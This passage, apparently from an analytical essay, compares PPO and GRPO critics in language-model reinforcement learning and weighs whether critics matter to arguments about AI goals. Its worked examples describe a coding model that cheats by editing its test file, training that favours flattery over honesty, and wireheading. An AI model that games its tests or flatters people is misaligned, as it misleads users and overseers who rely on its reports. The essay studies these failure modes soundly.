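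They explain the results with two measurements of a method's gradient estimate. The first, which they call alignment, has nothing to do with AI alignment. It is the cosine of the angle between the method's average update and the true policy gradient, so it equals 1 when the two point the same way. The second, the noise scale, is the variance of the estimate divided by the squared length of its average. If c is the alignment, ν the noise scale and B the batch size, the expected cosine between one actual update and the true gradient is approximately

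$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

As the batch grows, ν/B shrinks and the cosine approaches c. Bootstrapping through an imperfect critic typically lowers both numbers.

Suppose GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 4,000, heavily bootstrapped PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 1,000, and lightly bootstrapped PPO has c = 0.98 and ν = 2,000. With these invented values, the formula gives the following cosines.

| Responses per update | Heavily bootstrapped PPO | Lightly bootstrapped PPO | GRPO |
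|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 4,096 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 65,536 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

GRPO overtakes heavily bootstrapped PPO at about 4,300 responses. It overtakes the lightly bootstrapped version only at about 46,500, and by then the two are nearly equal.

Wei and colleagues tested this account on two simulated control tasks: Pendulum, in which the policy swings up a pole, and HalfCheetah, in which it makes a two-legged figure run. In these tasks they could estimate the true gradient from about two million attempts. In HalfCheetah, the formula predicted the measured cosines with a typical error of 0.003, and every version of PPO had lower alignment than GRPO. PPO had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons.

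Longer tasks are noisier because one final reward has to train more actions. GRPO's noise scale in HalfCheetah rose from 144 when an attempt had 5 actions to 4,032 when it had 200. GRPO also needed larger batches to catch up with PPO on longer tasks. In Pendulum, it overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO at 4 attempts per update for the shortest task, 256 for the middle one and 65,536 for the longest. In the longest version of HalfCheetah, lightly bootstrapped PPO still led at the largest batch tested.

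The language-model experiments used mathematics problems and terminal tasks. A 3-billion-parameter model answered each mathematics problem in one turn. In the terminal tasks, a 4-billion-parameter agent typed commands for up to 64 turns, and hidden tests scored the result. The table gives average test scores in per cent. α sets how much PPO relies on observed rewards, and lower values mean more bootstrapping.

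| Task | Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
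| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |

Wei and colleagues count a method as ahead only if its lead exceeds twice the standard error. By that rule, GRPO caught up at these batch sizes:

| GRPO compared with | Mathematics | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, α = 0.1 | GRPO leads from 1,024 | not tested |
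| PPO, α = 0.5 | Tie from 1,024 | Tie from 2,048 |
| PPO, α = 1.5 | Tie from 256 | Tie from 2,048 |

The critic's extra computation is worthwhile when responses are scarce. In the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 responses per update scored 33.8% using an estimated 91 GPU-hours, while GRPO needed 512 responses and 342 GPU-hours to reach 32.9%. The PPO estimate excludes about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining shared across the PPO runs, but PPO would still have used less computation even with all of it included. At 2,048 responses, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less computation.

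The comparison is limited because the terminal results come from one training run per method, and each task used a single starting model. In the language-model runs, GRPO also divided its advantages by the group's standard deviation, so the two methods did not have exactly the same optimum. The formula describes one update to a fixed policy, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that PPO and GRPO may follow different paths over many updates.

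In the control tasks, PPO at λ = 1, where the critic is only a baseline, scored within 0.004 (on a scale from 0 to 1) of the most lightly bootstrapped version at every batch size. If this holds for language models, developers could keep most of a critic's benefit without letting its errors bias the policy and possibly the goals it learns.

### Four ways to repair the critic

Several teams in 2026 looked for ways to make critics cheaper or more reliable. They disagree about what was wrong.

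Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, blame the design of the ordinary critic, which reads a partial response and outputs a number in a single pass. Results from complexity theory suggest that some value functions are too hard for any fixed-depth network to compute in a single pass, however wide it is. To test this, they trained ten critics at each size, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to predict how often one fixed policy would succeed. The larger critics were hardly more accurate, and results varied sharply between random seeds.

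Their generative critic writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent average reward, because the chance of success depends on which policy is finishing the solution. The generative critic's error was lower at every critic size and fell as the critic grew. GPT-5, which was not trained on this policy's results, had an error of 0.129 on this task, compared with 0.051 for a trained critic with 8 billion parameters.

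In reinforcement learning on mathematics, training with the generative critic gave an average score of 51.9% over six benchmarks, compared with 50.2% for GRPO and 50.4% for PPO with an ordinary pretrained critic. More than 80% of the gain over GRPO came from two small benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, and GRPO scored higher on AIME 2025. Each training step took about 2.1 times as much compute as in standard PPO.

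Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, accept that critics are sometimes bad and switch them off when they are. They use the explained variance, which compares the critic's errors with the spread of the rewards:

$$\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R-V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}.$$

If four responses have rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the critic's predictions partway through them are 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.7, the explained variance is 0.74, and the critic is a better baseline than the average reward. If the predictions are 0.2, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the explained variance is −1.3, and the average is better. EVPO calculates the explained variance for each group of responses and uses the critic only when it is positive.

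Pan and colleagues found that early in training the critic added more noise than it removed. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, the critic's explained variance stayed low for about 150 steps while the policy made little progress. With the switch, the success rate in Sokoban was 60.4%, compared with 31.4% for PPO and 15.6% for GRPO. In competition mathematics, the scores were 41.6% with the switch, 37.3% for PPO and 37.9% for GRPO. These are the best scores reached during training, measured on only 32 test problems per task with 16 attempts at each, so they probably overstate the gains.

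EVPO guarantees that the advantages vary no more than they would under the better of the two baselines, but it does not guarantee a better policy. It chooses the baseline using the same rewards that the update learns from. Strictly, this breaks the condition that a baseline must not depend on the sampled action, so the switch could introduce a small bias.

*Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (AsyPPO) aims to reduce the resources needed for training by replacing the full-size critic with two small ones. Two copies of the same pretrained model make nearly the same mistakes, so averaging their estimates achieves little unless they are trained differently. AsyPPO trains each critic on a different half of the responses to every prompt. With a 14-billion-parameter policy and two 4-billion-parameter critics, accuracy was about 3 points higher than with GRPO, and the small critics reduced peak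 memory by about 20% compared with standard PPO.

AsyPPO also uses the critics for more than baselines. It skips the policy update at the 20% of tokens where the critics agree most, on the theory that there is little to learn there. The critics therefore help determine which of the policy's choices training can change, and the baseline identity does not cover that effect.

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* traces the instability to ordinary implementation choices. Its main test used 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve. A sound method should reach nearly 100% on them, so a failure suggests a flaw in the method. The researchers started with a widely used implementation of PPO, which collapsed, and changed one thing at a time.

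They replaced PPO's clipping rule with one that limits the absolute change in a token's probability, so the limit is the same for rare and common tokens. They also restricted the critic's predictions to the range of possible rewards. The usual critic can predict any number, even when every reward is 0 or 1, and in their runs its predictions did fall outside that range. The new critic's output passes through a curve that turns a raw value of 3 into 0.90 and never reaches 1.

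Next, they trained the critic only on observed rewards. With bootstrapped targets, the critic's explained variance had risen to almost 1 while the policy remained unstable. The critic was partly predicting its own earlier predictions, so its high explained variance was a misleading sign of quality.

The last repair is to stop normalizing advantages across the batch. As a policy nears its best performance, its advantages and updates shrink towards zero. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation scales them back up, so training keeps updating the policy on what is mostly noise. The recipe also adjusts λ to the length of the response and can give the critic the reference answer, which the policy does not see.

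On a larger set of about 40,000 problems, this recipe beat both an earlier critic-based recipe and a version of GRPO that sampled 16 responses per prompt. It beat GRPO on one 30-billion-parameter model and tied with it on another. These comparisons match the number of responses but do not count the critic's computation.

POISE and VIMPO, from earlier sections, offer a different way out, since they estimate value without training a second large network.

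### What the comparisons leave out

The reasons laboratories give for dropping or restoring the critic are memory, stability, the computation needed to generate responses, and the length of tasks, not AI alignment. The main experiments measure accuracy, success rates, win rates and computation, so they don't show what a model pursues when the reward and the intended task differ.

Two of the papers come close to the subject. In one, Ahmadian and colleagues describe learning from human feedback as a form of AI alignment and also examine fluency, diversity and robustness to noisy rewards. But their main measure is how often a model's responses win comparisons, and a model could win by doing what people want or by learning what the judge likes.

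Shan and colleagues argue more directly that critics resist reward hacking. They contrast critics with process reward models, which score each step of a solution and add those scores to the reward. A policy can learn to collect these scores without solving the problem. A critic's predictions serve as a baseline, which doesn't change the objective on average.

The argument is sound for a critic at λ = 1, but it covers only hacking that exploits the critic's errors. With bootstrapping, the policy can exploit those errors, and no critic protects against flaws in the reward itself. Suppose a coding model has a 20% chance of passing its tests until it opens the test file to edit it, after which it always passes. An accurate critic would predict 0.2 before that step and 1 after it. With heavy bootstrapping, the step would get an advantage of about +0.8 and the routine steps around it almost none,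 whereas GRPO would give the same credit to every token in the response. A better critic could therefore teach the model to cheat from fewer examples, as it does with honest skills.

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* shows that the algorithm can affect behaviour outside training even when training reward is similar. On the small set of problems, runs with and without batch normalization reached comparable training rewards, but those without it did better on AIME 2025, which was not in the training data. A fixed λ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but its AIME score peaked early and then fell. Giving the critic the reference answers had a similar effect. These differences are in mathematical skill, but they make it harder to assume that two methods with equal training reward produce the same model.

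Comparing a laboratory's models from before and after a switch would not show whether the critic affected their goals, because the switches changed much more than the critic. VAPO added seven techniques at once, and SAO changed the clipping rule and the number of responses per prompt. A difference in the models' goals could come from any of these changes, or from new data and rewards.

The runs by Wei and colleagues would be a better place to look. GRPO and the two versions of PPO started from the same model, with the same hidden tests deciding the reward, and at 2,048 responses per update they finished within 0.6 points of each other on the terminal tasks. To run the faulty-test experiment from the previous section on such agents, researchers would need to repeat the training with more seeds and with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

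## Whether a critic is a crux in arguments about AI goals

Nobody seems to have run the matched experiment that would show whether a critic changes a language model's goals, so the debate rests mostly on theory. Some alignment researchers treat the critic as a crux, meaning a point whose resolution would change their conclusion, because a system with a learned estimate of value looks more like an agent that wants something. Others regard it as a detail of how training computes an update.

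Part of the disagreement arises because people use "critic" for two different things. The critic in PPO fine-tuning affects only the training updates, while the value network in a chess program that searches ahead scores candidate moves during the game. An argument about a critic that helps choose actions may not hold for one used only in training.

### Reward as a cause of updates

The best-known case against the idea that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward is *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), by the alignment researcher Alex Turner. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. An example is someone who would rather get the reward without eating the pizza than eat the pizza and get no reward. The definition concerns behaviour, so an agent can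 meet it without representing reward internally.

In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to the "model-free policy gradient setting, including algorithms like PPO and REINFORCE". A model-free agent does not plan with a model of its environment. The note covers both PPO, which has a critic, and REINFORCE, which does not.

In Turner's argument, an update makes an agent's recent actions more likely in similar situations, and so strengthens whatever processing led to them. If a person rewards a robot each time it puts trash in a bin, the updates strengthen processing such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. The robot may later learn that a button delivers the reward, but this gives it no reason to press the button, because training has strengthened the processing that deals with trash and none that aims at reward.

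One objection is that training selects agents that get high reward, so it should favour agents that want reward. Turner replies that training selects equally for everything that accompanies reward, just as training in CoinRun selected for reaching the right-hand end of the level. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce people who mainly pursue fitness.

Turner also rejects an appeal to convergence theorems, which guarantee that some algorithms find the policy with the highest reward. He argues that if these theorems described real agents, a person's learning algorithm would force them to cross the world for cocaine. The theorems assume that the agent tries everything, which would soon kill a real agent. This assumption is the gap in premise 2 of the shared-optimum argument, although Turner uses it to argue about what agents want.

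He thinks the choice of algorithm might affect whether an agent comes to value reward, and he allows that some algorithm could reliably produce reward optimizers. But the choice should not affect his other claim, that reward is a source of updates and not a statement of what the designers prefer, as long as the algorithm uses reward to compute those updates.

The best argument that the critic does matter is that it changes which steps get credit. With heavy bootstrapping, an accurate critic concentrates the update on the step that secures the reward, as in the earlier example of a model that opens its test file. If a reasoning model first writes that editing the file will make the tests pass, that thought gets most of the credit. By Turner's own account, strengthening such thoughts is how an agent becomes a reward optimizer.

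This reply implies that a critic can affect how fast a habit grows. It doesn't show that GRPO would avoid the habit, because GRPO strengthens the same sentence along with everything around it. The reply also assumes that the model already has such thoughts, which a language model may get from its training text. Turner says he has not analysed the effect of pretraining, and for language models that omission matters more than the critic.

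The pseudonymous writer Gwern agrees with Turner on this point, although he disagrees with him on much else. In 2024, in the comments on Turner's post *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he described PPO as a fairly small variation on REINFORCE and said he knew offhand of no difference between them that mattered for safety, except that PPO works better. He made the remark in passing and gave no proof. It also applies to PPO as people normally use it, and a shared network or a badly wrong critic with a low λ could be an exception.

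*RL in Name Only?* offers some theoretical support. In the usual setup, only the policy's own tokens change the state, which makes the decision problem so simple that it hardly needs reinforcement-learning methods. This description fits an agent in a terminal less well than a model that answers a mathematics question in one go, because the computer's replies also enter the agent's state.

### Estimates of future reward

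Another commenter on the 2024 post argued that critics do matter. REINFORCE multiplies each update by the reward, whereas other methods use the action value Q, the advantage A or the temporal-difference error δ, which estimate how an action affects the total reward to come. The commenter concluded that REINFORCE doesn't really maximize total reward, that the other methods are attempts to do so more consistently, and that better attempts will probably follow.

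For PPO at λ = 1, the mathematics does not support this conclusion. If R is the reward still to come after an action, then by definition

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_t\mid s_t=s,\;a_t=a\big]=Q^{\pi}(s,a).$$

REINFORCE therefore already uses a noisy estimate of Q. An exact critic would assign the same credit on average, with less noise. That can make training more efficient, but it doesn't direct the policy toward future reward if REINFORCE would have directed it toward something else.

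The commenter had a stronger case about the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose account of reinforcement learning Turner had criticized. Bostrom describes algorithms that gradually build an evaluation function, as a backgammon program does when it learns to judge positions. In his view, such an agent's final goal is always to maximize future reward, and learning only improves its estimates of which states serve that goal. An agent that understood the world well enough might therefore take control of its own reward signal, which alignment researchers call wireheading.

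A backgammon program of this kind picks its move by evaluating the positions each move would lead to. Q-learning also chooses actions using its value estimates. Bostrom's description fits these systems much better than PPO.

Even for these systems, Bostrom's conclusion also assumes that the program's evaluation function rates control of the reward signal highly, because the program seeks whatever that function rates highly. The program learned the function from past rewards. If it has never taken control of its reward signal, its experience has not taught the function to rate that outcome correctly. The program might still rate it highly by reasoning from a good enough model of the world, but it might not. CoinRun's critic, which valued the end wall instead of the coin, shows how much such a function can differ from the reward.

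The thread also discussed where the field is heading. One participant cited Ahmadian and colleagues' finding that REINFORCE outperformed PPO in fine-tuning language models. The commenter replied that such fine-tuning builds no new capabilities and that DreamerV3 is a better guide to the future. DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on futures simulated with that model, which a critic evaluates. But when it acts, the policy chooses actions without searching ahead or using the critic. DreamerV3 may be a step towards more capable agents, but it resembles PPO in this respect.

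### A critic as a handle on goals

Seth Herd, who has worked on computational models of decision-making in the brain, sees the critic as an opportunity. His post *Human preferences as RL critic values* proposes locating an AI's goals in a critic that engineers could edit. He thinks the brain's dopamine system acts as a critic even for abstract things, so a person who values freedom has a critic that responds to that concept. Engineers might prompt an AI of this design to think about human flourishing, then strengthen the connections from the active concepts to the critic, which would make the system value what it was thinking about.

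Herd acknowledges that this would leave a lot unsolved. Engineers would still have to decide what the system should value and find the concepts that represent it inside the network. The values might also shift later, when nobody could correct them.

The commenter who raised the heroin example added that a person's reward circuitry alone would not contain enough information to recover the person's values. Herd answered that the critic trained the actor, so the critic is still in charge "minus generalization errors".

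The exception in Herd's answer is large, because generalization errors are what make a learned goal differ from the intended one. In CoinRun, the actor ran past the place its critic rated most highly, and editing the critic at that stage would not have changed where the agent went.

Suppose that engineers edit the critic of a finished PPO language model so that it rates honest answers more highly. The model's answers stay the same, because the model doesn't use the critic to produce them. If the engineers then resume training at λ = 1, the edit changes only the baseline, so by the baseline identity the average update is the same as before. At a lower λ, the edit would affect the credit for individual tokens, but training on new outcomes would gradually undo the edit unless the engineers froze the critic. Herd's handle would therefore have almost no effect on a model of this kind, though it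 would work immediately in a system that uses the critic to compare possible actions.

Simon Skade's *What Values May an AI Learn?* (2026), part of an introductory series on alignment, explicitly uses a critic of the second sort. His imaginary chatbot has an actor that proposes a reply and a model that predicts how the user will respond. The critic predicts the reward from the model's internal activity, which Skade calls its thoughts. If the predicted reward is high, the system sends the reply, and otherwise the actor looks for a better one. Skade notes that current language models lack these separate parts, and uses the design because it makes the problem easier to analyse.

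He then asks whether the critic would learn to value honesty. The model has beliefs about the world, and the critic could learn to mark down replies that contradict them. But a model that predicts users must also represent what users believe, and the critic could just as easily learn to mark down replies that contradict users' beliefs. Suppose the person giving feedback is wrong about one question in ten and rewards exactly the answers they agree with. A critic that scores answers by whether they are true predicts the reward correctly nine times in ten, and one that scores them by whether the person agrees predicts it correctly every time. Training a critic to predict reward therefore favours agreement over honesty.

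This conclusion doesn't depend on having a critic. Suppose that, on one of the questions the person gets wrong, two of eight sampled answers repeat the mistake and earn 1, while six state the truth and earn 0. GRPO gives each flattering answer an advantage of +1.73 and each honest one −0.58. PPO, with a critic that predicts 0.25, gives them +0.75 and −0.25. Both algorithms teach the model to flatter because the reward favors flattering answers.

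The critic does affect where the learned goal would be. Skade sees it as an advantage of his design that one component determines the system's goals, so researchers know where to look. A commenter doubted that they would find anything familiar there, arguing that the world is rich enough to push any accurate model of it towards similar concepts, while a critic learns from a single number per trial, which leaves far more freedom in what it can learn. Another commenter replied that a critic takes the model's concepts as input, and that a single number per trial from a capable judge can carry a lot of information over a whole course of training.

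A system without a critic can still weigh its options. Skade describes present language models as having learned to reason in goal-directed ways without separate components. A model trained with GRPO can write out two plans, predict what each would lead to and choose between them, all in its own text. Its goal is then whatever guides that comparison, and the policy's weights determine it.

### Searching ahead

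The sharpest dispute between Gwern and Turner concerns AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. One neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from a position. A tree search uses the network to explore possible continuations, and the program picks its move from the results. The network then trains on those results and on who won the game.

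Turner argued that reward is not the optimization target even here. The program learns an evaluator from the reward signal, then searches for positions that the evaluator scores highly. It might therefore be pursuing something that correlated with reward in training, such as winning or capturing pieces. He accepted that the program would be optimizing reward if most of its strength came from searching directly on the true reward.

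Gwern replied that search corrects the evaluator's mistakes, because a search that runs long enough reaches finished games, whose results are the true reward. In his view the network is a cache that saves the search some work. As evidence, he pointed out that when programs of this kind are ahead, they give up pieces or territory to make the win safer. Their reward depends only on who wins, and they don't keep material just because it usually goes with winning.

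The two positions are compatible, and a small example shows how. A program is ahead and can either play safely, which wins 98% of the time, or attack for a bigger margin, which wins 90% of the time. Its evaluator overrates large margins and gives the attack 0.99 and the safe move 0.95. Suppose that a share w of the search's evaluations come from finished games and the rest from the evaluator. The search then scores the moves as

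$$\text{attack: }\;0.90\,w+0.99\,(1-w)\qquad\qquad\text{safe: }\;0.98\,w+0.95\,(1-w).$$

The safe move scores higher once w exceeds one third. Below that threshold, the program pursues positions its evaluator rates highly, as Turner expects, while above it the true result determines its choice, as Gwern expects. The share of the search that reaches real outcomes varies with the task and the budget.

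Gwern's evidence distinguishes winning from capturing pieces as a goal, but not winning from reward, because in Go AlphaZero is rewarded if and only if it wins. Its search covers only board positions and includes no option to tamper with the score, so AlphaZero never faces the kind of choice that Turner's definition of a reward optimizer requires.

Most work that people want from language models is very unlike Go. An agent that repairs software can't simulate a whole project to its end and read off the true reward, so a search would have to stop after a few steps and rely on a critic's estimate, which puts w near zero. The agent's choice of action would then depend on what the critic had learned to predict, including any tendency to rate edits to test files highly that it picked up from the rewards. Planning at run time is thus a crux, unlike the choice between PPO and GRPO, because it connects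 the critic to behaviour, and the critic's mistakes have the most influence when the search is shallow.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of hypothetical "brain-like" AI, makes a related point in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). He expects future AI to be a form of actor-critic reinforcement learning that plans with a model, which he considers closer to MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, than to a language model. Such an agent judges its plans with a learned value function. When it acts on a plan, the resulting reward corrects the value function, so most errors don't last.

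He makes an exception for actions the agent cannot undo, such as rewriting its own reward function, because the correction comes too late. He makes another for actions the agent deliberately never tries, as when a person avoids a drug for fear of addiction. By contrast, a present-day language model's weights normally stay fixed once people are using it, so no new reward corrects it and any wrong generalization can persist.

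### How much comes from imitation

For current language models, Byrnes thinks the source of a system's abilities matters more than whether it was trained with PPO or GRPO. A pretrained language model outputs its predictions of human text. When such a model does something skilful, he argues, the explanation is 99% that a human would write something like it in similar circumstances. In the brain-like AI he expects, the explanation would be 99% that the action is part of a plan that the system wants to carry out because of its rewards.

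He supports the figure with an invented example about a hard mathematical proof. A model with random weights might produce the proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, a pretrained model with 0.1%, a model after training on human or AI feedback with 1%, and a model after training on automatically checked answers with 30%. If each doubling of the probability counts as one bit, pretraining supplies about 156 bits and the two later stages about 8 combined. Pretraining's share is therefore 95%, so 99% is better read as "nearly all" than as an estimate.

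In July 2026, he defended the claim again in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*. Reinforcement learning had grown a great deal by then, and he roughly guessed that it used about 20% of training compute. But he cited estimates suggesting that even if it used half, it would supply only about 0.01% of the information that training puts into the model. The model learns something from every token during pretraining, whereas a long attempt at a problem whose answer is checked yields little more than pass or fail.

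Byrnes also argues from the way models reason. Reinforcement learning generally rewards the final answer and does not push the reasoning to stay readable, so strong training should make the reasoning drift towards gibberish. The reasoning has become odd in places but is still mostly readable. A commenter objected that readable text can hide a lot, since models, like mathematicians, may think in ways they only partly put into words. Byrnes conceded that training could have added new ways of reasoning but maintained that it could not have transformed the model completely.

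Byrnes also cites a 2025 study in which models without this kind of training could usually solve the problems that trained models solved, given up to a thousand attempts. He warns that the study used open models and early methods. But NVIDIA researchers reported that trained models solved problems the starting models never solved. Byrnes suspects that long problems explain this. If a solution needs 20 correct steps in a row and the starting model gets each one right 10% of the time, it succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts. Raising the rate to 95% per step gives a success rate of 36%, although the model could already get each step right some of the time.

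The measure depends heavily on the task. In this example, going from 10⁻²⁰ to 36% is about 65 bits, far more than in the proof example, even though the model learned nothing new at any step. Byrnes points out that a random model's chance of success would also be far lower on such a problem, so pretraining would still account for most of the improvement.

The more serious objection is that the number of bits a model learns doesn't measure their effect on its goals. A commenter on the 2026 post argued that pretraining mostly teaches facts, such as which pastry a particular bakery is known for, and that goals could take up very little information yet matter most. Byrnes replied that pretraining also produces goal-like behaviour. A pretrained model continues "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, and if the model has access to tools, such a continuation can become an action.

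In the coding example, raising the share of attempts that edit the test file from 0.1% to 90% takes about 10 bits. Byrnes uses the same step, from 0.1% to 90%, to illustrate what reinforcement learning contributes to an ability, and compares it with 322 bits from pretraining. But the 10 bits that make a model reliable at a task could as easily make it reliable at cheating, so reinforcement learning can supply a small share of the information and still have a large effect on what the model pursues.

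Byrnes would probably accept much of this, since his own conclusion about safety isn't reassuring. He holds that abilities built by reinforcement learning come with a ruthless pursuit of the reward, and that imitation gives models a more human range of behaviour, faults included. He supposes that most of the nice behaviour in a pretrained model is reliable, but that a little would turn into betrayal given the chance. Training on human feedback removes rude and incoherent behaviour but can't separate the reliable kind of niceness from the dangerous kind. Training on checked answers selects for success by any means, which increases the dangerous kind. He takes it as a bad sign that a comparatively small amount of this training has already produced visible cheating.

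This argument applies equally to PPO and GRPO, because both start from the same pretrained model and reward success on the same checked answers. Byrnes would change his mind about a language model if most of its abilities came from reinforcement learning, whether or not the training used a critic.

### The pull of the starting model

Byrnes describes training on human feedback as "a gentle thumb on the scale", partly because the KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Some people trust this restraint more. The algorithms that led to PPO and GRPO increasingly limited how far an update can move the policy's probabilities. They argue that a model trained this way should seldom come up with a bizarre strategy unless it has already succeeded with something similar. The standard example of what they hope to avoid is a wish-granting machine that, asked to get someone's mother out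 of a burning building, blows the building up and throws her clear.

The limits on each update give weak protection against large changes over many updates. PPO's clipping measures change from the policy just before the batch, not from the original model. If a token's probability can grow by a factor of about 1.2 per batch, a token that starts at 0.1% can reach 90% in 38 batches.

A penalty for leaving the reference model does measure distance from the starting point. The objection is that it constrains sentences rather than plans, so a model can write fluent paragraphs that lead naturally to blatant cheating. The arithmetic supports this objection. In his course lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert gives 0.05 as the fixed penalty coefficient β in one current open-source training library. If a plan has probability p under the reference model, always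 following it adds log(1/p) to the KL divergence, provided the wording is otherwise normal. The table shows what this amounts to for a response of 1,000 tokens.

| What the policy does | KL divergence from the reference model | Penalty at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows a plan that the reference model follows once in 1,000 attempts | 6.9 | 0.35 |
| Always follows a plan that the reference model follows once in a million attempts | 13.8 | 0.69 |
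| Writes text in which the reference model gives every token a probability of 1% | 4,605 | 230 |

If passing the tests earns 1, either plan is worth its penalty whenever the alternative is failure, but strange text never is. Byrnes mentions that when a laboratory optimizes hard against a learned reward model, the policy finds meaningless strings that score well, such as the same word repeated many times. The penalty is very effective against such strings but has little effect on a decision that takes only a few tokens.

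The penalty does protect against cheating when an honest route earns the same reward. In the coding example, it keeps repairs 200 times as common as edits to the test file. But if the test is faulty, no honest repair may be able to pass it. At β = 0.05, the formula for π* then multiplies the odds of an edit, about 1 to 1,000 under the reference model, by exp(20), or about 485 million. In this case, where the two goals favor different actions, the optimal policy edits the file more than 99.999% of the time.

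Many recipes for training reasoning models have no KL penalty, but some of the pull toward the original model remains. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. At similar performance on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities much better. The paper found that forgetting depends on the KL divergence between the trained and original models on the new task. Among the many solutions that succeed, reinforcement learning favours those with low divergence, while supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far from the original model.

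They attribute this to where the training responses come from. In reinforcement learning, the policy samples its own responses, so training can only strengthen responses the policy already sometimes produces. Lambert's lecture similarly distinguishes the KL penalty, which a developer adds and tunes, from the shape of the optimization, which depends on whether samples come from the policy or from a dataset. PPO and GRPO both sample from the policy, so this effect applies to both.

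Training tends to end near the perfect policy closest to the reference model, but it isn't guaranteed to reach it. In the example with one wrong and two right answers, the closest perfect policy has a KL divergence of 1.20 from the reference model, and the farthest, which always answers C, has 2.30. The ordinary gradient ends up at about 1.41 without a critic, which is closer to the nearest solution than to the farthest. If the only successful response to a problem is a cheat, the nearest solution is also a cheat.

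### Swapping GRPO for PPO

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with GRPO and then switches to PPO. It keeps the same starting model, rewards, prompts and KL penalty, sets λ to 1, gives the critic its own network, and discards the critic after training. The table shows how the switch would affect each argument.

| Argument | Would the swap change its conclusion? | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
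| Turner: agents trained by policy gradients seldom come to want reward above all | No, because his scope note covers algorithms with and without a critic | Planning directly on the true reward |
| Gwern: PPO and REINFORCE do not differ in safety | No | A difference between them other than performance |
| The 2024 commenter: estimates of future reward make an algorithm a better reward maximizer | Yes by the commenter's reasoning, but the average update stays the same | An agent that picks actions by their estimated value |
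| Herd: the critic is a handle on the system's goals | No, because the model does not consult it | Keeping the critic and using it to choose actions |
| Skade: learning to predict reward favours flattery over honesty | No, because the reward makes the same mistakes | More accurate feedback |
| Byrnes: imitation keeps language models fairly human | No | A larger share of abilities from reinforcement learning |
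| The KL anchor keeps strategies unsurprising | No, if β is small either way | Dropping the penalty, or rewarding tasks with no honest solution |

Only one row contains a yes, and that answer depends on an inference that the definition of Q undermines. The other rows don't contain a yes because each argument concerns something the swap doesn't change, such as the reward, the source of the training responses or the way the finished system picks its actions.

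Labs would seldom make such a clean swap. They would usually also drop GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which they could do without adding a critic. They might also choose a λ well below 1 or shared weights, and either would give Turner and Gwern more reason to reconsider.

If the laboratory kept the critic and let it choose among possible continuations, several rows would change together. Herd's way of steering the system would work, Skade's analysis would describe the system directly, and Turner and Gwern would again be arguing about how far the search reaches. A laboratory could also do this with a model trained by GRPO, by training a critic separately and attaching it to the model. So the change that matters to these arguments doesn't have to come from the training algorithm.

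The swap could still matter to Byrnes indirectly, by saving computation. Wei and colleagues found that PPO could match GRPO's scores with less computation when responses were scarce. If a laboratory used the saved computation for more reinforcement learning, more of the model's abilities would come from reward and fewer from imitation. That would give Byrnes more to worry about, but so would doing more reinforcement learning with GRPO on extra chips.
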